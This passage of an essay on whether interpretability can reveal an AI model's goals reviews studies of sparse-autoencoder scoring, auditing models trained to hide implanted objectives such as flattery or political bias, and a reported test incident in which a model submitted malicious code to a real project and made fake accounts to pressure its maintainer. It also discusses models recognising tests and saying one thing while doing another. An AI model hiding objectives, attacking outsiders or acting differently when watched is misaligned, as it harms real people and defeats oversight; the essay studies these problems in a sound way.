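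Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, and prepared several versions of each. One was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained numbers with random ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the part that represents individual words. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

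They trained sparse autoencoders on each version, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model wrote an explanation of every feature. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those words. If the explanation captured something regular about the feature, these judgements should be more accurate than chance.

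In many settings the randomised networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and only the control fell to near chance. The gap between trained and randomised networks was clearer in the smallest models than in the larger ones, which is discouraging because today's leading models are far larger than any in the experiment. A high score therefore cannot by itself show that a feature reflects anything the network learned. Some of the regularity may come from the text, since a repeated word can leave a consistent trace even in a randomised network.

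An explanation may also compete with another sensible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's own criteria allow only one account of how a network does its task. They trained networks to compute simple true-or-false functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. For example, "exclusive or" is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two recipes give the same answer in all four possible cases, so the network's behaviour cannot show which one it uses. One would hope to find out by looking inside the network.

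In every case they examined, more than one explanation fit what they found inside the network. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms passed the causal tests that researchers use to match an algorithm to a network, and one algorithm could match different regions of the network's activity. A researcher who stopped at the first explanation that passed would have had no reason to suspect that others existed.

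Goals raise the same problem on a larger scale. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims to win their approval will act the same way whenever helping earns approval. To tell them apart, researchers need situations where the two goals lead to different actions, or an internal measurement that would differ between them. The result for tiny networks doesn't prove that large ones are equally ambiguous, and two explanations may differ in ways that are irrelevant to safety. But researchers who claim to have found a model's goal should be able to name the closest alternative and say which results would have been different if that alternative were correct.

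### Searching for a goal that someone has hidden

AI researchers can build a case where they know the answer and test whether a method reveals it, which Cajal and Nansen could not do. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about flaws in the automatic scoring used to train such systems, trained it to exploit some of them, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective investigated the model, and three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, but also probing the model's behaviour and searching its training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages.

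Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from one model with one objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 models in *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, each in two ways: by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

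The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used an auxiliary model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and did not look inside the network. The type of training mattered even more than the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where most tools did worse than ordinary conversation.

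These figures can stand in for detection probabilities, which lets us calculate how strongly a failed search suggests that a model has no hidden behaviour, assuming for simplicity that the auditor never raises a false alarm. A method that catches a hidden behaviour 22 per cent of the time misses it with a probability of 0.78. Finding nothing then favours the absence of such a behaviour by 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3 to one, which is hardly any evidence. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest models, where the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.134, or about 7.5 to one. An auditor who does not know which kind of model is being tested cannot tell which ratio applies. Repeating the search with the same tool may not help much either, if the tool cannot detect that particular behaviour.

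The assumption about false alarms is also generous. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often an investigator would "find" a goal in a model that had none. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not show. The investigator followed these false leads and succeeded in only 22.3 per cent of runs, well below its success rate with no special tool.

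### Tools that share a weakness

Silver chromate and methylene blue failed for different reasons, but anatomists viewed both stains through the same kind of microscope. A model's reasoning and its answers to questions are more closely connected than the two stains were, because the model under investigation produces both.

AISI faced this problem after testing Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network, and it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it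 was targeting as "personas", simulated characters in the exercise. Someone who trusted that reasoning might conclude that the model had not meant to hurt any real people.

Asking the model to confirm this would have added little. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, did ask it and found the same faulty inferences in its answers. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who used such assistants would have had the same file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Because these errors all favour the same conclusion, collecting more of them would not cancel them out. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they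 relied heavily on both sources and that it is unclear how anyone could verify either.

Tools that translate activations into text provide only a limited outside check. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that no one can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because no one knows what the activation encodes. The training rewards two copies of the model for rebuilding the activation from the description. A false description could still earn the reward if both copies used its words as a private code. Successful rebuilding therefore shows that the description carries information, but not that it is true.

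Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt and using different interpretability techniques. This is the right response, provided these methods could fail independently. A causal test, in which researchers change an activation and watch what the model does, is more independent of the translation than a second translation would be. Researchers can also check the training data, as they did when this tool led them to the data that had made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

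### Useful tools and true accounts

Guillery valued the neuron doctrine as a tool without thinking it accurate. Some interpretability researchers have deliberately chosen usefulness as their standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. This is a sensible policy for a team with a practical aim, and it means adopting a working framework without claiming that it is true. It would be a mistake, though, to later cite the framework's successes as proof that it describes the model's goals.

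A case from Sheshadri and colleagues shows that an investigator can uncover a model's bias without a theory of how the model represents it. Some of their models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the tools that read activations helped. A more successful method was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. On models with the weaker training against confession, this method succeeded in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for the other. It worked by exposing traces of the training conversations, so its success doesn't support any theory of how the model represented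 the bias.

A monitor can be valuable in the same way. If its alarms go off more often before misbehaviour than at other times, it gives people a chance to intervene, even when the explanation attached to an alarm is wrong. To justify the explanation as well, researchers need evidence about the cause.

### What the doubts do not establish

Golgi raised several sound objections to the neuron doctrine, but the nerve network he proposed instead failed the same tests. Sceptics of a claim to have decoded an AI system's goals can make the same mistake. They may infer from weak evidence for the claim that the system has no real goals, or that it is hiding a dangerous one, but weak evidence for one account supports neither conclusion.

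The experiment on random networks illustrates this. Heap and colleagues also measured whether a feature responds to one word or to many. In the trained networks, but not the randomised ones, features became less tied to particular words in the later layers, as they should if those layers deal with more abstract matters. This difference did not show up in the usual score, so the similar scores do not prove that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. They recommend routine comparison with random networks rather than abandoning the tool.

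Other researchers would replace learned features with a different unit. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's "neurons", which are arithmetic units that only loosely resemble nerve cells, are simpler to describe than most researchers had assumed. They compared these neurons with randomly chosen directions in the network's activity. Any proposed unit needs this kind of control, and showing that sparse autoencoders have faults would not have been enough to support the case for neurons.

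The same caution applies to good results from newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises in which a model could attack outsiders unconnected with its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, against 0.3 per cent for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise tests of their conduct. Better training could explain the fall, but so could better recognition of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment. The results therefore do not establish that the newer models are better aligned, or that they would attack if they thought no one was watching.

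### Where the comparison breaks down

AI researchers are in some respects much better placed than the anatomists were, because a language model's owners can copy it exactly and run it again from the same point with one thing changed. Cajal could not fuse a Purkinje cell with its neighbour and see whether the slide looked different.

The replay of the July incident, which AISI (2026) described in October, made full use of this. During long tasks, Mythos 5 works from a summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue while another program simulated the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

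After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet with all 16 additions in place, it still attacked in every sample, and even with a further section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25. Anyone who inferred the model's priorities from its answers would have predicted its actions badly, and only an experiment of this kind could have shown how badly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is that training favoured completing the task, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

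The AI case is also harder because two nerve cells at a given junction either have separate membranes or share one, which a good enough microscope could settle, whereas a goal may have no such boundary. Mythos 5 condemned the attack when questioned and carried it out when working, and it isn't obvious that either behaviour reveals its real goal. Lindsey notes that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If a model's goals vary with context, the system may have no single goal for any future instrument to find. Researchers could still establish what the model tends to do in each context and what inside it causes the differences.

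A model may also act differently because it recognises a test, whereas a slice of cerebellum looks the same whatever the anatomist hopes to find. In the 100 exercises, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time. So if a model doesn't mention a test in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their replay because they could not be confident what its behaviour there would mean.

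Known goals are also an imperfect substitute for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges diffusely from the whole of a model's training. Applying their success rates to an ordinary model is a little like applying Schäfer's jellyfish findings to the human brain, which proved correct but needed separate evidence. The human brain also stayed the same between 1891 and 1955, while a new AI model replaces the last within months and may not share its faults.

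The history of the neuron doctrine is a single case, famous largely because Cajal was right about so much, so it cannot show how often confident claims of this kind turn out to be wrong. Estimating that rate would require a collection of such claims, chosen without regard to how they turned out, and an independent way to check which were true. For hidden goals in AI systems, the 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues are a start, although they can be used to measure only how often an investigator misses a goal that someone put there, not how often people report one that does not exist.
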